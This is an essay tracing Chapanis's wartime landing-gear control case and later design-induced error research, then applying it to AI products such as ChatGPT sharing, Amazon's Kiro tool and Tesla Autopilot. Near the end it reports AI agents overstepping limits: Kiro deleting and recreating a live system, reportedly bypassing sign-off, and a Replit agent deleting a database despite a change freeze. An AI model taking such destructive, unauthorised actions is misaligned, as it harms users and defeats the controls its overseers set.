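# Chapanis, the B-17 cockpit and the case against blaming AI users

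## What Chapanis found, and how far the story is documented

Alphonse Chapanis (1917–2002) was an American psychologist and one of the founders of human factors engineering, the design of equipment around what people can reliably do. During the Second World War he worked for the US Army Air Forces at Wright Field, near Dayton, Ohio, where he investigated accidents in which pilots landed safely and then pulled up the wheels while the aircraft was still on the ground. He concluded that the cockpit was to blame, because the wheel control looked and felt too much like the flap control. Textbooks and design magazines still retell the case, and its reasoning carries over to artificial intelligence (AI). If the design of an AI system leads competent people into mistakes, blaming the user may leave the cause in place. The versions of the story in circulation disagree about the aircraft, the controls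 and the results, so anyone who applies it to AI needs to know which parts have evidence behind them.

An aircraft's landing gear is its wheels and the legs that hold them. On most large military aircraft of the 1940s, the gear folded away in flight. The flaps are hinged surfaces along the rear edge of the wings. A pilot lowers them for landing, because they let the aircraft fly safely at low speed, and raises them after touching down. A contributor to *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls* (2018), a discussion on a forum for aircraft enthusiasts, recalls reading that some wartime training bases fined students who forgot to raise the flaps, since flying gravel could damage them. The crew therefore had a routine reason to reach for the flap control soon after landing. If someone moved the gear control instead, the legs could fold under the aircraft's weight. The fuselage and propellers would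 then hit the runway, which could ruin both the airframe and the engines.

Wartime investigators called this "pilot error", meaning a crash or mishap blamed on what the pilot did. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, by the engineering psychologist Stanley Roscoe (1997), reports that the term appeared more and more often in accident reports as the war went on. A summary in the records of the 416th Bomb Group (1943) shows what such a finding could leave out. On 28 June 1943 a lieutenant was taxiing a Douglas Boston bomber from the runway to the parking ramp at Lake Charles, Louisiana, when the landing gear collapsed and wrecked the aircraft. The stated cause, that the pilot retracted the landing gear instead of the flaps, is true but incomplete. The summary omits where the two controls were and how alike they felt, so it contains nothing that would have helped the next pilot.

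### Roscoe's account

Roscoe tells the story in two paragraphs and dates it to 1943. Chapanis, then a lieutenant and the only psychologist at Wright Field, had to work out why the crews of P-47 fighters and B-17 and B-25 bombers so often raised the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. He noticed at once that the wheel and flap controls were side by side and, in most cases, were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers.

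The evidence that the design caused the accidents came from a fourth aircraft, the C-47 transport. Its wheel and flap controls were not next to each other and worked in quite different ways, and Roscoe writes that C-47 copilots never pulled up the wheels after landing. If carelessness or poor training had caused the accidents, C-47 crews should have had them too, since the same air force selected and trained them. The reasoning is good, but the comparison is much looser than an experiment. Transport crews flew different missions from bomber and fighter crews, and Roscoe gives no count of landings or accidents to support "never". The C-47's controls also differed in both position and movement, so the comparison could not show which difference mattered.

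Chapanis's remedy changed a third feature of the controls, their shape. Roscoe says that, as a quick wartime fix, a small wheel with a rubber tyre was added to the end of the gear control and a small wedge to the end of the flap control in "several types of airplanes". This is called shape coding, which means giving each control a distinct shape so that a person can recognise it by touch. The shapes also stood for what the controls did, which made them easy to remember. Roscoe writes that crews of the modified aircraft stopped raising their wheels after landing, and that the two shapes became standard worldwide after the war. A contributor to *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls* offers some support for the claim that the shapes became standard. While getting a French military transport certified for civilian use, the contributor had to replace its gear switch with one that carried a wheel,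 and needed a workshop to machine the wheel specially.

### What rests on memory

Roscoe says the history rests "largely on my recollections" and on many years of correspondence with people of the same generation or older. Roscoe took a doctorate at the University of Illinois in 1950 and does not claim to have seen the work at Wright Field. In the two paragraphs about it, Roscoe cites no wartime report, gives no number of accidents before or after the change, and does not say which types of aircraft received the new ends. Roscoe says only that it is "possible" that this was the first time anyone used a psychological principle to solve a design problem in aeroplanes.

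Chapanis published a memoir of his career, *The Chapanis Chronicles*, in 1999, more than half a century after the events. Recollections that late can be right about the main idea but wrong about dates and aircraft types. Agreement between the memoir and Roscoe would be weak corroboration, since Roscoe's knowledge of the episode may well have come from Chapanis.

Later writers have made the claim more absolute. Hall's article for designers, *Pilot Error, Chapanis and The Shape of Things to Come*, says that accidents "dropped to zero overnight". Hall lists both Roscoe and the memoir as references, and the claim probably comes from Roscoe's sentence about crews who stopped making the mistake. But Roscoe was writing only about the modified aircraft, and gave no timescale. A cheap fix could have prevented many accidents without ending them, and there is some reason to think that distinct controls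 do not end them. In the enthusiasts' thread *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, someone who works with a flying school describes an inexperienced pilot flying a twin-engined aircraft in bad weather, who reached for the flaps and retracted the gear even though the two switches were different.

Hall also says Chapanis worked alongside Paul Fitts, the psychologist who led the Army Air Forces' later research on cockpit design. The dates make this very unlikely for 1943. By Roscoe's account, the Psychology Branch that Fitts headed at Wright Field began in August 1945, and Chapanis had moved to Johns Hopkins University by 1 January 1946. They therefore overlapped for five months at most, about two years after the episode with the wheels. According to a footnote in Fitts (1947), *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, the volume that collected the Army's research, Fitts was at Air Forces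 headquarters when earlier work on control handles began. The mix-up is understandable, because Fitts and a colleague, Richard Jones, later studied the same confusion along with many others, and retellings such as The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) present their work as confirming what Chapanis had found.

Chapanis was also less alone in his thinking than popular versions of the story suggest. Joseph Weitz, a psychologist at the Army's School of Aviation Medicine in Texas, was reporting on shaped control handles by June 1944. In the preface to the 1947 volume, Fitts thanks two officers as "long-time advocates of standardization and simplification of the pilot cockpit" and credits a civilian flight-safety project with raising interest in reducing pilot error through better cockpit design. Fitts does not mention Chapanis there, but this proves little,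 because he was thanking people who had helped with the research in that book, and Chapanis had left Wright Field nine months before Fitts signed the preface.

### The trouble with the B-17

Most people who know the story associate it with the B-17, the four-engined "Flying Fortress". The Association for Psychological Science's short biography, *Alphonse Chapanis*, mentions no other aircraft. In its account, B-17s were crashing on landing at an alarming rate, and Chapanis noticed that the switches for the flaps and landing gear were identical and side by side. Roscoe put the B-17 second in a list of three aircraft.

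The most detailed objections come from the enthusiasts' forum, where the thread began in 2018 with a request for photographs of the controls before and after the change. Nobody produced a picture of the shaped ends. Someone asking on a pilots' forum, in *Looking for picture of B17 flap/gear switch mods*, found several images of the original switches but none of the modified ones. The enthusiasts did have Boeing's factory drawings on microfilm. The B-17 had toggle switches for gear and flaps, not the levers that appear in some popular versions of the story. According to the contributor who went through the drawings, the gear switch on every B-17E, F and G had a spring-loaded guard that a crew member had to lift before moving the switch, which means the factory was already fitting the guard before 1943. Someone who flies in a surviving B-17G adds that two light switches separate the gear switch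 from the flap switch, and that neither the gear switch nor the flap switch has a shaped end.

The contributor with the drawings concluded from this that by 1943 the B-17 had not had the problem for more than two years, and that the account attributed to Chapanis was partly or mostly made up. The P-47 also seemed an unlikely candidate, because its gear lever moved sideways and ended in a large ball, while its flap lever moved forward and ended in a small cylinder. Only the B-25 seemed likely, because its two levers were next to each other on the centre console, and the surviving B-25s that the contributor had been inside had ordinary knobs.

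These posts are anonymous or nearly so, and amount to a good lead. The observations about the B-17 switches are specific, and anyone with access to the drawings can check them, but the conclusions go further than the observations. Factory drawings show how an aircraft left the factory, so they might not include a field modification. The contributor had seen only a few B-25s and described the research on the B-25 and P-47 as very quick. A further argument, that rubber was too scarce in wartime for such a modification, is weak because each tyre was only the size of a knob. Roscoe also never wrote that the B-17 received the shaped ends, and his phrase "several types of airplanes" could be true without including it.

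Hall's article shows how details can change even when a writer researches them. Hall thanks the forum for information about the B-17 controls. One post there explains that the gear switch has a spring-loaded "flap", meaning a small metal guard, which must be lifted before the gear will come up. In Hall's version, the device keeps the gear from moving unless the *wing* flaps are up. Hall also says designers added it after Chapanis's fix, but the drawings show that the guard came first.

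Accident records are a better test than the drawings, and they contradict the forum on the main point. On 27 January 1944, a B-17G was taxiing after a training flight when someone moved the gear switch up instead of the flap switch, according to the American Air Museum's *Elisha P Houpt*, an entry on a member of the Eighth Air Force. This is the mistake in the story, and it happened on a late model that should have had the guard. The 303rd Bomb Group's *Missmanooki at the Boneyard* describes a similar accident on 19 December 1943, when a B-17G named *Missmanooki* was rolling out after a practice flight in England and its gear switch was accidentally moved up. The aircraft was so badly damaged that it was sent for salvage, but the account doesn't show that anyone was reaching for the flaps.

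Boeing, meanwhile, was still working on the problem or a closely related one. The 381st Bomb Group's *Silvery Seven (8) Staggered Forts* (2024), a history of one production batch, lists a single technical change in the 200 B-17Gs that Boeing finished in March 1944: a safety switch for the main landing gear. Switches of this kind usually cut the retraction circuit while the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. If this one did, it kept the gear down even when a pilot used the wrong control after landing, which is arguably a stronger remedy than a wheel-shaped knob. An undated photograph in the 303rd Bomb Group's *New Landing Gear Switch Location* suggests that somebody also tried moving the switch on at least one aircraft.

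B-17 crews did confuse the two controls, whether or not there was a guard. There is doubt about whether the B-17 was the leading example, whether its switches were identical and side by side, and whether a small rubber wheel completely fixed the problem.

### How common the confusion was

Pilots also made the mistake in aircraft other than Roscoe's three. Besides the Boston at Lake Charles, the 416th Bomb Group lost the use of an A-24 dive bomber on 27 October 1943, when a captain on an administrative trip to Tampa, Florida, inadvertently retracted the gear instead of the flaps. Douglas built both aircraft as well as the C-47, the transport whose crews supposedly never made this mistake, so whatever protected C-47 crews was not something Douglas did on all its aircraft.

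None of these four accidents involved a weary pilot landing after combat, the typical victim in Hall's telling. Two followed training or practice flights, one happened on an administrative trip, and the Boston was taxiing at a base in Louisiana. None of the entries lists an injury. The accidents show that rested people on routine flights, one of them a captain, could reach for the wrong control. But four easily found cases cannot represent the whole war, and fatigue may well have made matters worse for crews who had been in combat.

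William Jenkins is the best witness for the wider pattern. He was a civilian psychologist in Fitts's branch who tested which knob shapes pilots could tell apart by touch. In his introduction to those tests in the 1947 Fitts volume, he wrote that confusion between flap and landing gear controls caused "one of the most common accidents". He said the problem arose in aircraft where the two controls were close together and had nothing to distinguish them, and he thought pilots were especially likely to pick the wrong control when changing to an unfamiliar type. Jenkins was writing within about a year of the war's end, at the airfield where Chapanis had worked, and had no stake in Chapanis's reputation. He gave no figures, so "most common" is his informed judgement. He also wrote, in the present tense, that the controls in some aircraft "are not coded", and he recommended that the authorities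 decide which shapes should go on which controls. Whatever Chapanis fitted to gear levers in 1943 had therefore not reached those cockpits by the time Jenkins wrote.

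## Design-induced error: the evidence from pilots, knobs and accident rates

A design-induced error is a mistake that competent users make more often because of the equipment's design. By July 1967 the phrase was in an official title, the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Design-Induced Pilot Error*. It is easy to overuse, because a machine's design plays some part in almost any mistake made with it. The cockpit research sets no formal test, but the studies together suggest three signs: competent people keep making the mistake, its rate differs from one design to another, and changing the design lowers the rate.

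These marks are not equally strong evidence. If experts keep making a mistake, more training probably won't remove it, but the task may be hard on any equipment. A difference in error rates between two designs is better evidence, provided the people and conditions are similar. The best evidence is a fall in errors after only the design changes. Roscoe's account of the C-47 and the shaped controls would meet the whole test if it included figures.

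### Mistakes that experienced pilots admitted

Late in 1945, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones began asking pilots about mistakes in the cockpit. They wrote two reports, one on 460 errors in operating controls and one on 270 errors in reading instruments and signals. The second, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), describes their method. The team interviewed 50 pilots individually and recorded them on magnetic wire, interviewed another 50 in small groups, and got back 524 printed forms. The question about instruments asked pilots to describe in detail "some error which you have made" in reading an instrument, detecting a signal or understanding instructions, or an error they had watched someone else make. All the accounts were anonymous, and Fitts and Jones kept only detailed ones from the person who made the error or an eyewitness.

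The control errors most resemble the confusion of wheels and flaps. An undated newspaper story, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, reports an Air Force study that appears to be this one. Half the errors were substitutions, in which the pilot operated one control in place of another. Nearly a fifth were adjustment errors, such as moving a control too far or too slowly, and nearly another fifth were cases of forgetting. In the rest, pilots moved a control the wrong way, moved it unintentionally or could not reach it.

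Confusing the flaps with the wheels was the second most common error, accounting for one in eight. The most common, about a fifth of the total, involved the handles for engine power, which controlled the fuel mixture, propeller pitch, fuel and supercharger. A pilot had to move these in a fixed order to increase power and in the reverse order to reduce it, but few aircraft had them arranged in that order. Robert Garrett, an accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, told the newspaper both that cockpits should be standardised and that pilots needed more training.

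The instrument errors fell into nine categories.

| Type of error | What went wrong | Share of the 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-revolution | Combining two or more pointers, or a pointer and a numbered window, into the wrong number | 18% |
| Reversal | Reading a movement backwards, so that the correction made things worse | 17% |
| Signal | Missing or misreading a light, horn, hand signal or radio signal | 14% |
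| Legibility | Failing to see the markings clearly | 14% |
| Substitution | Reading one instrument or pointer for another, or failing to find an instrument | 13% |
| Inoperative instrument | Trusting an instrument that was not working | 9% |
| Scale | Misjudging what the marks on a dial stood for | 6% |
| Illusion | Believing bodily sensations that conflicted with the instruments | 5% |
| Forgetting | Not checking an instrument | 4% |

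The most common mistake, described by 36 pilots, was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The instrument had to cover about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet, and did so with three pointers on one small dial. Most of the errors came from misreading one of the two slower pointers, and most left pilots believing they were higher than they were. One B-29 pilot, practising landings at night, hit the ground short of the runway, bounced, and kept flying.

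Experience did not prevent these mistakes. Of the 270 instrument errors, people flying as first pilot made 125, cadets made 48, and copilots or qualified pilots in further training made most of the rest. Fitts and Jones wrote that practically all pilots reported occasional errors with the controls, "regardless of experience or skill" (quoted in The Mobility Forum). This is good evidence that competent people kept making the mistakes, but it can't show whether experience made them rarer, because nobody recorded how many hours each group had flown.

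The same gap affects every comparison in the two reports. These were errors that pilots remembered and chose to describe, not a sample of crashes. Only 187 of the 524 printed forms contained an instrument error, a smaller yield than from the question about controls. Fitts and Jones thought pilots might make fewer errors with instruments, or might fail to notice or remember them. The B-17 appears in 21 of the accounts and the AT-6 trainer in 47, but Fitts and Jones attributed such differences roughly to how much each type was flown. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) called the approach the critical-incident technique and classed it as a way to find and define problems, not as a controlled experiment.

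Fitts and Jones also assumed from the start that many so-called pilot errors were really due to design. They said so openly and had other research to support it, but the assumption meant that their categories could not have shown the equipment to be free of fault. Not everyone accepted their view. The December cover of Air & Space Forces Magazine (1947) advertised an article on "psycho-analyzing 460 pilot errors", as though the problem were in the pilots' minds.

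Eleven of the 270 accounts involved misread hand signals, which copilots typically took as the order to raise the wheels. In one case, a pilot who had spent months flying B-26s was taking off in a B-25 and reached up for the rudder trim, which is on the ceiling in a B-26. The copilot took the raised hand for the signal and retracted the gear. At about the same moment an engine coughed, the pilot cut the power, and the aircraft slid to a stop on its belly. All four people aboard got out safely. A wheel-shaped knob would not have prevented this, since the copilot moved the control he meant to move. Fitts and Jones suggested replacing nearly all hand signals with spoken commands or mechanical devices.

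### What changed when experimenters changed the equipment

Testing whether design alters the error rate requires comparing designs on the same task. Fitts and Jones give an example in their discussion of reversal errors. The artificial horizon is an instrument with a bar that stays level with the real horizon while the aircraft tilts around it. Its designers expected pilots to read the bar as easily as the view outside, but pilots did not. Walter Grether, a psychologist in the same laboratory, suggested that this was because pilots see the horizon as fixed and their aircraft as moving only in clear weather. In cloud, he reasoned, the cockpit becomes the fixed background and the bar seems to move, so pilots read the tilt backwards and steer further into it.

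Other instruments on the same panel followed the opposite rule. In a left turn, the needle of the turn indicator went left while the bank pointer on the artificial horizon went right. M. J. Warrick, also at the laboratory, ran experiments on such conflicts. People did almost equally well with either rule when every instrument followed it, but they made a great many errors when they had to switch quickly between instruments that followed different rules. Fitts and Jones give no figures for this result. The errors came from using the instruments together, so an engineer who tested each one separately would have found nothing wrong.

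Joseph Weitz and William Jenkins did the equivalent work on control handles, and both have chapters in the 1947 volume that Fitts edited. In three experiments, Weitz moved controls from the positions people had learned and found that they made fewer errors when the handles were coded. This result applies directly to the wheel and flap controls, since Jenkins thought pilots were especially likely to pick the wrong control when changing to an unfamiliar aircraft. The experiments also separate the effect of the handle from that of its position, which the comparison with the C-47 could not do.

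To find out which knob shapes to use, Jenkins blindfolded pilots, had them identify knobs by touch, and recorded which ones they confused. Knobs that look quite different can still feel alike, so a designer who chooses them by eye may gain very little. Jenkins used the errors to put together sets of eight shapes that people seldom confused.

These experiments are the best support for the claim that changing a design lowers the rate of error, but they measured choices in a laboratory, where blindfolded volunteers were concentrating on the shape of the knob. A pilot who has just landed may be watching the runway and listening to the tower, and may close a hand around a small wheel without noticing it. Shape coding works only if the person notices the shape. A guard or latch gives an inattentive pilot another chance to stop, because the control won't move until the pilot makes a separate deliberate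 movement.

### The Bonanza and the Baron

The wartime story lacks numbers, but accident records from three decades later provide them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed every case between 1975 and 1978 in which the pilot of a light aircraft accidentally retracted the landing gear. In *Safety Recommendation(s) A-80-56 through -58* (1980), its letter to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the NTSB wrote that these accidents typically happened when a pilot meant to raise the flaps after landing. Most involved two Beech models, the single-engined Bonanza and the twin-engined Baron.

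Bonanzas made up about 30% of the single-engined aircraft with retractable gear but had 16 of that group's 24 accidents. A Bonanza was therefore about 4.7 times as likely as a comparable aircraft to have such an accident (accidents divided by percentage of the fleet, 16/30 against 8/70). Barons made up 16% of the light twins and had 21 of 39 accidents, which gives a ratio of about 6.1 (21/16 against 18/84). Chance is a poor explanation, because if accidents had followed the Bonanza's share of the fleet, it would have had about seven, and the odds of 16 or more would have been roughly one in four thousand.

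A pilot can make this mistake only after landing, so each model's share of landings would be a better basis for comparison than its share of the fleet. If Bonanzas flew more often than their rivals, or made more short trips, that would explain some of the excess. To explain all of it, each Bonanza would have had to land almost five times as often as a comparable aircraft, and each Baron six times as often, which seems very unlikely because people bought these aircraft for much the same purposes.

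Later figures for Beech's twin, the Baron, make it hard to believe that Beech's customers were simply worse pilots. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Baron Safety Review*, which covers 1982 to 1993, gives 4.7 accidents per 100,000 flight hours for Barons and 5.4 for comparable twins. Investigators blamed the pilot in nearly 80% of the Baron accidents and about 68% of the others, so accidents blamed on the pilot come to about 3.7 per 100,000 hours in both groups. Baron pilots were therefore about as error-prone overall as pilots of comparable twins, yet they were nearly five times as likely to extend or retract the gear at the wrong time. That last figure includes pilots who forgot to lower the wheels before landing, a different and more common mistake, so it can't serve as a second measurement of the same ratio.

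Pilots' habits are harder to separate from the design. The NTSB noted that many of the pilots who retracted the gear were under stress or distracted, and were more used to aircraft with the two controls in exactly opposite places. Beech had put the gear switch to the right of the throttles, where most other manufacturers put the flap switch. A pilot trained on another aircraft could therefore reach for the flap switch in its usual place and move the gear switch instead. EAA's *Hands, Mind, and Heart*, an article for amateur aircraft builders, describes the same danger for any pilot who reaches instinctively for a control in a new cockpit. Every aircraft maker knows that its customers will have flown other types, so the error is not simply a fault in the pilots' training. As with Warrick's instruments, Beech's layout might have been harmless if everyone else had used it.

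The NTSB identified four problems in the two cockpits. The knobs were too similar to tell apart by feel, and the controls were in nonstandard positions. A horizontal bar carrying the control wheels hid both controls and obstructed the pilot's reach. The gear control had no guard, so a single movement could start retracting the wheels. Because the same aircraft had several of these faults, the accident counts can't show how much each one contributed. In *Design-Induced Landing Gear Retraction Accidents*, its summary of the investigation, the Board said inexpensive corrections were available.

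It asked the FAA to require standard positions and a guard or latch on new Bonanzas and Barons, and a guard on existing aircraft with the unusual layout. It also wanted a wheel-shaped knob on Bonanzas from before 1963. The date suggests that later Bonanzas already had such a knob. If so, the remedy Roscoe credited with ending the wartime accidents had not been enough in a cockpit where the gear control was in the wrong place and had no guard.

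Section 23.777 of the US federal aviation regulations already covered where the gear and flap controls should go, and section 23.781 covered the wheel-shaped knob. But the basic instrument panel in these aircraft was 35 years old, and the FAA allowed Beech to keep building them under its original approvals, so the better standards had not reached their cockpits.

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. According to AOPA, Beech did move the gear switch to the standard position on Barons and on the Bonanza 36, starting with the 1984 models. This made a good in-service test possible, because similar pilots were flying nearly identical aircraft with the controls in different places. If the layout caused the accidents, the newer version should have had far fewer of them per landing. AOPA's figures combine the older and newer Barons, so they can't show whether it did, and the strongest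 evidence that a new layout reduces these errors still comes from the laboratory. AOPA advised pilots of the older Barons who were used to other aircraft to touch nothing while rolling out after landing. That advice is sensible and free, but it relies on pilots' memory at a point when they are known to forget.

Many of the older aircraft are still flying. On 11 April 2026, a 41-year-old pilot landed a Baron built in 1980 at Stevensville, Maryland, in daylight and good visibility. According to the accident record on NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the Board's findings, the pilot reached for the flaps during the landing roll and moved the gear lever instead. The warning horn sounded and the pilot immediately realized the mistake, but the locks holding the wheels down had already released. The gear collapsed and the aircraft slid into a drainage ditch, which damaged its left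 wing but did not injure the pilot. The official probable cause is "inadvertent retraction of the landing gear lever during the landing roll" by the pilot. The record contains nothing about where the lever was, how it felt or whether it had a guard.

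## Whether AI users' mistakes are caused by design

Companies that build or run AI systems also use the phrase "user error". The case against blaming AI users begins with the claim that many failures attributed to users are induced by design, so how often they happen depends on the system as well as the person using it. If that is right, redesigning the systems should prevent more of these failures than warnings or training will.

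In *Fitts's Law*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen writes that "pilot error" was usually designer error, and credits Fitts with anticipating Nielsen's rule that when a user does something wrong, the designer is at fault. Nielsen extends the argument to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf and may ask for approval along the way. Nielsen compares a large "Approve all" button beside a detailed list of proposed changes to a Delete button next to Reply, and argues that pausing the agent should be the easiest action on the screen, while approving something drastic should be deliberately awkward. Nielsen credits Fitts with documenting the identical wheel and flap levers and does not mention Chapanis.

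Others reach similar conclusions from broader human factors research. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz warn that people get most of the blame for poorly designed systems. They rely heavily on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge about the monitoring work that automation leaves to people. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* calls it "inappropriate" to hold users accountable for an AI system's performance when they often know little about its limits. Neither work cites Chapanis or Fitts and Jones. The B-17's wheel and flap controls illustrate this argument about AI, but most of the people making it did not derive it from that case.

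### From cockpits to computers

In *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989) adapted the questions that Fitts and Jones had asked pilots in their wartime research and used them to collect reports of errors in flying, driving and using computers. They sorted these reports into the original categories. The categories for control errors fit the new reports better than those for reading instruments, and the control errors that people made in cars and on computers were very similar.

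The 1989 findings support the comparison only up to a point, because mistakes in the same category can have different causes. A driver who presses the wrong pedal and a typist who presses the wrong key have both made substitution errors, but moving the pedals apart doesn't show a designer how to arrange a keyboard. The weaker result for instruments also matters more for AI than it did for the computers of 1989, because a chatbot has few controls and many mistakes come from believing what it displays. The closest error in Fitts and Jones's list is trusting an instrument that was not working. The 1989 findings are therefore most useful for AI products with buttons, checkboxes and permissions, and least useful when the problem is a wrong answer.

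### The checkbox in ChatGPT

OpenAI's ChatGPT lets users share a conversation by link. In 2025 the sharing window contained an unticked checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with "Allows it to be shown in web searches" underneath. *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* reports that Fast Company described the second line as smaller and lighter than the label. According to Search Engine Journal, the magazine found more than 4,500 shared conversations in Google's index, some of which contained names, résumés or confidential work.

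OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear", according to Fortune (2025). Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, then announced that the company was removing the option. Stuckey said users had to choose a chat and then tick the box to opt in, but conceded that the feature gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains how users might have misunderstood the dialog, a mistake that many commentators could not understand. The word "discoverable" is jargon. To understand the line below it, a user must know that a link can be open to anyone but almost impossible to guess, that "web searches" means Google and not a search inside ChatGPT, and that a website can choose which pages search engines list. Willison adds that people skip past such windows as fast as they can. Since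 hardly anyone would want a private chat on Google, a user could sensibly assume that the box did something else.

Most of these users probably ticked the box deliberately but misunderstood what it did, much like the copilot who mistook a raised hand for the order to retract the gear. It is unclear how many users made this mistake. There is no total to compare the 4,500 links with, and some people who ticked the box may have wanted strangers to read their chats.

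Removing the option doesn't show what caused the mistakes either, because it prevents them whatever the cause, just as fixed wheels on an aircraft prevent pilots from retracting them by mistake. To show that the wording was responsible, OpenAI would have had to give some users a clearer version and compare how many people ticked the box in each version.

Meta's AI app offers a rough substitute for that experiment. It had a button marked "Post to feed", which the app explained as sharing the conversation publicly "so anyone can see it", next to a button for sending a link to specific people. Willison thinks this wording is excellent. Yet people published intimate conversations. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of publicised AI incidents, lists medical questions and legal concerns among them. The comparison is loose, because Willison saw the wording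 about seven weeks after the press reported the problem and suspects that Meta may have just changed it. If the wording was already that clear when people posted those conversations, a better label would not have been enough for OpenAI, and removing the option was the better remedy. That would favour redesign over warnings, since such a label is a warning.

### The outage at Amazon

The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (February 2026) reports that employees of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, connected two outages with the company's own AI coding tools. Four people told the newspaper that in mid-December engineers had let one tool, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate" part of it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Three employees said that an older tool, Amazon Q Developer, had played a part in an earlier outage.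 The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, adds that the tools had operator-level permissions and that nobody else had to review their changes.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the December event affected a single service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual work, and that the claim of a second AWS outage was entirely false. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

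The two accounts differ on AI's role and on whether there was a second outage, but in both the access was too broad. Permissions are as much a part of a system's design as the position of a switch, even if a user sets them, so "misconfigured access controls" describes a design fault as well as somebody's mistake.

Amazon's response fits that reading. Alongside staff training, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so one person's decision is no longer enough. This is close to the guard that the NTSB wanted on the Beech gear control. Accounts of the earlier rule differ. Wang and colleagues, working from press reports, write that Kiro bypassed an existing two-person sign-off requirement because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access, whereas The Decoder reports that AWS introduced mandatory review only after the incidents. Both could be true if the older rule covered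 changes that engineers made themselves but not changes made by a tool using their access.

This case still rests on analogy. Amazon says the same problem could occur with any tool, but the causal argument is about how often it occurs. Testing that argument would require comparing outages per thousand changes between engineers working by hand and engineers using Kiro with the same permissions, or before and after peer review became mandatory. Amazon's statement includes neither comparison. A rise in total incidents would prove little, because the Financial Times reported that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and more use brings more failures even if each change is no riskier.

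In March the dispute moved to Amazon's retail site. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting at which staff were to discuss them. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company nevertheless described the cause as unrelated to AI, and said that its own systems had let an engineering team's "user error" spread further than it should have. That explains why the damage spread, but not why a professional engineer believed the advice. If the tool had displayed the age of the wiki page beside its answer, the engineer might have checked.

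### Relying too much on the machine

Following a machine's bad advice is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes this from the opposite failure, doing nothing because the system raised no alarm. It attributes automation bias to technical design, but also to the user's experience and confidence and to the organisation's rules.

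Their main example of the user's contribution is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. In 2016 the company's president, Jon McNeill, tested it and admitted in an email to driving past exits while "immersed in emails or calls". McNeill knew this was not a recommended use, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Weeks later, in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Wang and colleagues cite a fatal 37-minute trip in which the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds.

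Sellen and Horvitz describe older research in which even highly motivated volunteers, asked to watch for rare events, struggled to keep their attention up for more than about half an hour. Even competent people therefore can't follow a warning to stay alert for long. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" seemed to have played a part.

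In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched the feature on, and suspended the feature for drivers who kept failing to pay attention. The alerts were still warnings, but the suspension was closer to a latch because it took the choice away. The recall could have been a far larger before-and-after test than any in the cockpit research. But in November 2024 Kahn and colleagues wrote that its effect was not yet clear, and by then the regulator had opened an investigation into the update. Even if crashes had fallen, it would not be clear which change was responsible, and the same problem applies to the four faults in the Beech cockpits.

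Studies that compare designs directly are smaller. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested AI assistance on 23 pilots in simulations of real fatal accidents. An agent with a simple interface that alerted pilots sparingly and without being asked improved safety dramatically. A naive design could increase fatal accidents because its language model sometimes produced false information. This is good evidence that the way engineers build an assistant affects how its users fare, but weaker evidence about the interface, because the pilots with the worse assistant also got worse information.

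Timing allows a cleaner comparison, because the advice can stay the same. Sellen and Horvitz report that people's decisions can change depending on whether an AI system's recommendation arrives before they have formed a judgement or afterwards, as a critique. The effects are complex, and no one order is best for every task. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society makes a stronger claim, citing reviews of the research, that people perform significantly better when the system indicates its current reliability. The comparative evidence about AI therefore concerns over-reliance. The ChatGPT checkbox is much more like the wartime switches, but the case for blaming its design rests on that resemblance and on OpenAI's admission.

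### Slips and misplaced trust

Critics can object that B-17 pilots and AI users make different kinds of mistakes. A pilot who reaches for the flap control but grabs the landing gear control has made a slip. The pilot already knows what should happen, so giving the controls different shapes helps immediately. Someone who believes a wrong answer from an AI has made an error of judgement, and a false paragraph looks just like a true one. Shape coding has no obvious equivalent here, because a designer who could reliably mark the false answers could remove them instead.

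AI systems also behave less predictably than switches. The gear control did the same thing every time, whereas a language model's output is probabilistic, so it may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. An agent can also do damage when its user has made no mistake. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database, although the founder had ordered a freeze on all changes. "Design-induced user error" seems the wrong term for this case, and blaming the founder would make even less sense.

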